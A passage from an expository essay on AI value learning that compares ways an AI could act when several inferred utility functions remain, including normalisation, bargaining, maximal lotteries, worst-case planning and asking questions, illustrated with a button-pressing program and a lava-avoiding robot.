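Kosoy welcomed the project but thought its scope was extremely ambitious. She expected a real-world demonstration to take many people many years. The researchers replied that they meant to use only artificial toy settings. Kosoy also advised them to begin with agents that are separate from their environment and, because of the risks, to avoid practical systems that could compete with neural networks until the theory was much further along.

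In her reply, she also said she was fairly optimistic that some formula of this kind for inferring utility functions was correct. But she was "far from confident" in the one from her talk, which she said was just her best guess after thinking for a short time.

The bridge transform itself is better established. Kosoy and Appel proved that a more detailed description of the world never makes it look as if fewer programs are running, and that applying the transform to its own results changes nothing. They also showed that their theory agrees with the standard one for an agent that is separate from its environment, as long as nothing in that environment simulates the agent. These proofs cover finite sets of programs and physical states. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists what is still missing, including a natural simplicity prior, a proof that agents can learn effectively, and any analysis of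 how much computation the transform requires.

The article's physical states are also classical, while the real world is quantum. Kosoy told Filan that she had found a way to describe quantum mechanics within the theory and believed she could prove that this description gives the usual predictions. At the time, she had worked out the details only for some simple special cases.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that the rate of progress was good for the hours people had put in, but most of the work still lay ahead. Since then, Kosoy has published on a form of learning in which the learner may give several answers at once, and Appel has led a paper on making decisions when each hypothesis allows a range of probabilities. Both papers contribute to the general theory of learning that such an AI would need, but neither is about finding a person in a model of the world. Nobody appears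 to have run the bridge transform on a model of realistic size.

Kosoy has named two theorems that would make her more confident in the inference. One would show that if an agent's g is high enough, its utility function is almost unambiguous in the long run. This theorem seems to need some further condition, because the puzzle solver's g was over 1,000 bits and the rule still left it unclear whether the solver wanted blue in round 7.

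The other theorem would show that if an AI infers an agent's utility function and acts on it with better information than the agent has, then in the long run the agent does better, as measured by its own utility function, than it could have done alone. The pizza drone is a good test of any such result, because its choices don't show whether it has a false belief that a better-informed AI could correct or cares more about front-door deliveries.

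## What should an AI do with the utility functions that remain?

Suppose an AI has scored the candidate utility functions and several are still reasonably probable, but it has to act. It could pick one arbitrarily or use the most probable one. It could rate each option by its average utility, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, or by the lowest utility that any candidate gives it. It could also treat the candidates as voters or ask the person.

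For the button program, let U be the number of green presses in the 20 rounds, and let V be the number of rounds that match the program's actual presses (blue in rounds 7 and 13, green otherwise). An AI that can cover either button can bring about any sequence of presses. The table compares three sequences, first with U and V unscaled and then with V multiplied by 10. The averages give U and V equal weight.

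| Option | U | V | Average | Lowest | Average with 10V | Lowest with 10V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All green | 20 | 18 | 19 | 18 | 100 | 20 |
| The program's own pattern | 18 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 109 | 18 |
| Green except in round 7 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 104.5 | 19 |

On the original scale, the options tie on average, and the compromise has the best worst case. Multiplying V by 10 gives the program's own pattern the best average and all green the best worst case. But V and 10V rank all options and gambles in the same order, so nothing the program does could show which to use.

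Better probabilities don't solve this. If U is eight times as probable as V, all green has the highest average on the original scale, but the program's pattern does once we multiply V by more than 8. Choosing by the worst case is even more fragile, because the result also depends on the zero point. Adding 5 to V changes the three lowest figures to 20, 18 and 19, so all green wins. Choosing by the average gives the same result as before, since every option gains the same amount.

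There is still a good argument for averaging. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* summarises a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining several people's utility functions into one. If the combined function must rate x at least as highly as y whenever everyone does, it has to be a weighted sum of the individual functions, plus a constant. However, the theorem doesn't specify the weights, and multiplying V by 10 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 10. *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2010) studies a version in which each person, and society as a whole, may have a set of utility functions instead of one.

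### Choosing a common scale

A *normalisation* rescales every candidate utility function by the same rule so that an AI can add them up. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare several of these rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematical problem is the same.

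*Range normalisation* rescales each candidate utility function so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. This assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally whichever candidate is right. *Variance normalisation* rescales the candidates so that each has the same variance across the options, which assumes that typical differences between options matter equally whichever candidate is right.

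Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the case of Sophie to argue against scaling all theories to the same range. She gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids lying absolutely and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad under the first as those ten billion lives are under the second. Sophie then shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if she is as sure of utilitarianism as she could reasonably be.

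They prefer to normalise by variance because they want theories with equal credence to have equal influence. A theory that rates all options the same has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. With ordinary geometric distance, equal influence means equal variance. Another measure of distance leads to range normalisation instead, and they admit that the ordinary one isn't obviously correct here. Their second argument, based on how much a theory gains by its own standards from a tiny increase in its credence, also leads to variance.

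Both rules leave U and V on their original scale, because each function ranges from 0 to 20 across all possible sequences, with a variance of 5. The rules differ on the strict behaviour-matching function, which rewards only the program's exact pattern. Switching from all green to that pattern loses 2 green presses, a tenth of U's range, but gains the strict function's whole range. Under range normalisation, the average is higher for the pattern if the strict function is more than a tenth as probable as U. At odds of 8 to 1 against the strict function, the AI still copies the program's blue presses.

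Normalising by variance makes this much worse. Only one sequence in 1,048,576 gets a 1, so the strict function's standard deviation is about 1/1,024, and normalising multiplies the function's values by about 1,024. The value of the 2 green presses falls to 2/√5, or about 0.89. The strict function now wins unless it is more than 1,145 times less probable than U. Equal say is a bad aim for a list that includes functions nobody would propose except to fit the data, though it may be a reasonable one for moral theories that people have argued for.

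In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong reports that he, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord found no rule clearly better than the others in every way. He calls range the dumbest of them but finds that it has the best formal properties. One is that duplicate options don't affect it. Suppose a shop sells tea, water and juice. One candidate utility function assigns 1 to tea and 0 to the rest, and an equally probable one assigns 1 to water and 0 to the rest. Tea and water tie under both range and variance normalisation. If the shop adds a second, identical tea, variance normalisation makes tea worth 2 by the first candidate and water worth about 2.3 by the second, so the AI buys water. Under range, tea and water still tie.

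Range does change when an added option sets a new extreme. Suppose the AI could also replace the program's panel with one that has only a green button and runs for 100 rounds, so U would be 100 and V would be 0. A green press is now worth 1/100 and a matching round is worth 1/20. The new panel still doesn't have the highest average, but the original three options no longer tie, and the program's own pattern now comes out ahead. Armstrong notes that no acceptable normalisation avoids this kind of dependence on options that the AI doesn't take.

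Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would reduce the problem by normalising once across every decision someone might face, giving more weight to the more probable ones. If we normalise each decision separately, we treat every decision as equally important under every candidate, and an AI can end up choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. They accept that normalising across all decisions is much harder to use, because someone has to know where an option falls among all possible options.

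Another approach is to give one thing the same value under every candidate utility function. A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested using a dollar, but added that this could go badly wrong if dollars hardly matter under one candidate, because that candidate's other values would become enormous. Some models instead start with a fixed scale. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the unknown true reward of every outcome lies between −1 and 1, which limits how much can be at stake under any candidate.

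Nash's solution from bargaining theory doesn't require the utility functions to share a unit. The AI calculates how much each candidate gains over some default outcome, multiplies the gains, and picks the option with the largest product. Suppose the default is random pressing, which scores 10 on average by both U and V. Then all green has a product of 10 × 8 = 80, the program's pattern also has 80, and green except in round 7 has 9 × 9 = 81. Multiplying V by 10 multiplies all three products by 10, so the compromise wins on any scale. The result now depends on the default instead. If the default is to leave the program alone, V is already at its maximum of 20 and there is nothing to bargain over.

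### Letting the candidates vote

Voting needs only rankings, so it also avoids the problem of scale. Kosoy's outline of PreDCA mentions a *maximal lottery* as one way to combine the AI's hypotheses about the world, with votes weighted by each hypothesis's prior probability. The same rule could combine candidate utility functions.

The rule starts from margins. If candidates with 60% of the weight rank tea above water and the other 40% rank water above tea, then tea's margin over water is 0.2. A lottery p over the options is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

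Σ p(x) M(x, y) q(y) ≥ 0,

where M(x, y) is the margin of x over y and the sum runs over all pairs of options. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains this as a game against an adversary who may pick any other lottery and still can't get a positive expected margin. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, and notes that a computer can find such a lottery efficiently by linear programming.

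If one option beats every other in a head-to-head vote, the lottery picks it for certain. Otherwise it may randomise. The man who always orders coffee is compatible with three candidates that all put coffee first but then differ:

- tea, then water, then juice
- water, then juice, then tea
- juice, then tea, then water

With equal weights, tea beats water, water beats juice and juice beats tea, each by two votes to one. If the shop has no coffee, the maximal lottery assigns tea, water and juice a probability of 1/3 each. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends maximal lotteries for training language models, partly because they handle such cycles and need only pairwise comparisons.

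Engineers who train a language model on people's comparisons usually fit a single reward function to all of them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this is already a voting rule. With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function, the fitted rewards rank responses by how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative. This is the 18th-century Borda rule, and adding a near-duplicate option can change its result. Suppose 60% of the weight favours tea over water and 40% favours water over tea, and the shop also offers the same water in a chipped glass, which everyone ranks just below water in the ordinary glass. Tea wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two. Water in the ordinary glass wins 40% against tea and 100% against the chipped glass, an average of 70%, so the Borda rule now ranks it above tea, while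 the maximal lottery still picks tea.

For an AI that acts on someone's behalf, the main drawback of voting is that it ignores how much is at stake. If U has 51% of the weight, all green beats the program's pattern however much V might matter. A replacement panel that gave 21 green presses would also win, although it would gain only one press according to U and lose everything according to V. When U and V have equal weight, every comparison is a tie, so the rule doesn't favour the compromise.

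### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out an early risk-averse method in detail. Their starting point is an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot but fails to anticipate some of what the robot will meet. They treat the written function, or *proxy*, as evidence about what the engineer wants. The assumption is that an engineer is likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

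P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the proxy's behaviour in training)

A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes's rule then gives probabilities for the true reward. If the training maps contained only grass and dirt, every reward for crossing lava fits equally well, because no value for lava would have changed the robot's behaviour on those maps. The robot should therefore be uncertain about the reward for lava, even if the proxy assigns it zero.

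Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes 4 steps, one of them over unfamiliar ground, and the route around takes 6. Three values for the unfamiliar ground are equally probable:

| Route | Ground worth −10 | Ground worth 0 | Ground worth 10 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Around | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

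A robot that maximises the average goes straight across, just as it would if it were certain that the ground was worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average is always equivalent to planning with the average reward function. They therefore had the robot maximise the lowest figure, which sends it around.

In simulations, robots using this method mostly avoided lava, even when they had no category for it and worked from raw sensor readings. They did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The behaviour they reasoned from then depended on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to find a weighted sum of the raw readings that matched it. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked better than taking it once for a whole route, because the robot has a limited sample of reward functions and any single one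 is unlikely to be pessimistic about every kind of ground at once.

The worst case needs a reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how much the robot's behaviour depends on which one is used. If the robot measures every option against one particular option, it will take that option unless another is better by every candidate utility function. Compared with leaving the button program alone, all green scores 2 higher by U and 2 lower by V, so the AI leaves the program alone. Multiplying V by 10 makes no difference. If all green is the reference point instead, the AI covers the blue button throughout. Of the reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average behaviour in training worked best, which they attribute to the test maps being similar to the training maps.

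Later work has kept the basic idea. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to find a cautious policy, including comparison with a baseline. A softer form of caution is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average value. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner knows the reward of every square on a small grid except one. The route through the unknown square has an average value of 8.0, and another route has 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the 8.0 to 2.7, so the cautious learner takes the other route.

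These examples are easier than the choice between U and V because the candidates agree on every reward but one, and the shared rewards provide a common scale.

### When is it safe to choose arbitrarily or cautiously?

Kosoy suggested that an AI using PreDCA could probably resolve the remaining ambiguity arbitrarily, or perhaps by a risk-averse method. One way to test the arbitrary choice is to work out, for each candidate, how much would be lost if it were right and the AI maximised another. With the original panel, maximising V when U is right gives 18 green presses out of a possible 20, and the reverse mistake is equally small. If the AI can install the 100-round panel, maximising U when V is right scores 0 out of 20. The candidates are the same in both cases, so the larger loss comes from what the AI can do. An arbitrary choice is therefore safest for an AI with few options, but a powerful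 AI has the greatest need for a safe method.

Caution works well when few utility functions remain, at least one of them is close to the truth, and the AI has a harmless default, but any of these conditions can fail.

Judging actions by their worst case across the candidate utility functions gives a candidate with a probability of one in a billion as much influence as the most probable one. If the candidates include both U and −U, any action that is better than the default under U is worse under −U, so the AI can never justify departing from the default. An observer has to either drop improbable candidates first, which requires a cut-off, or use a rule such as the average minus two standard deviations, which requires a common scale.

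Leaving the true utility function out of the candidates is just as bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. A robot whose candidates all give lava a value of 0 or more will drive into it, however cautiously it weighs them.

The default may not be harmless either. A drone that hovers until it is sure where to land will eventually run out of battery over the street. In the table of routes, the cautious robot gives up a possible 16 to avoid a possible −4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and give the example of a robot that avoids an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

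### When do questions help?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the remaining uncertainty well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops the method in that direction. If the robot can ask what the unfamiliar ground is worth and get a reliable answer, it will go around when the answer is −10 and straight across otherwise. It can then expect (4 + 6 + 16)/3 ≈ 8.7 instead of 6, so a robot that maximises the average should ask as long as asking reduces its expected utility by less than about 2.7.

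A robot that maximises the worst case wouldn't give up any utility to learn the answer. It can already guarantee 4 by going around, and if the answer turns out to be −10, it still gets only 4. So strict caution gives an AI no reason to find out more, which is a serious fault in an assistant.

A question can distinguish between two candidate utility functions if they predict different answers. Someone sent to buy coffee for a man can phone him and ask whether he would like tea or water instead. This works because we assume, under both candidates, that he knows what he wants and will say so.

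Without a normative assumption, people's answers to questions about what they want are only more behaviour. A man who wants water but reliably asks for the opposite of what he wants will say "tea", just like a man who wants tea. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing an agent's policy in more environments can't resolve this kind of ambiguity, and a conversation is one more environment. An AI that has the man's full program could even work out his answer without asking him. The answer is useful to the AI only if it treats what people say about their wants as better evidence than the rest of what they do. This normative assumption is much more natural than most, but it can fail when people don't know what they want or when the AI's wording influences their reply.

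The AI also can't find out how the scale of U compares with the scale of V by asking questions. It can ask someone who wants green how much they would risk for one more green press, but the answer only describes U. Nobody can report how strongly they would have wanted V if they had wanted V instead. If an answer rules out U or V, the AI no longer has to weigh them against each other.

The button program can't answer questions because it can only output button presses. The AI would have to ask the program's owner, who may know whether pressing blue in rounds 7 and 13 earns a bonus.
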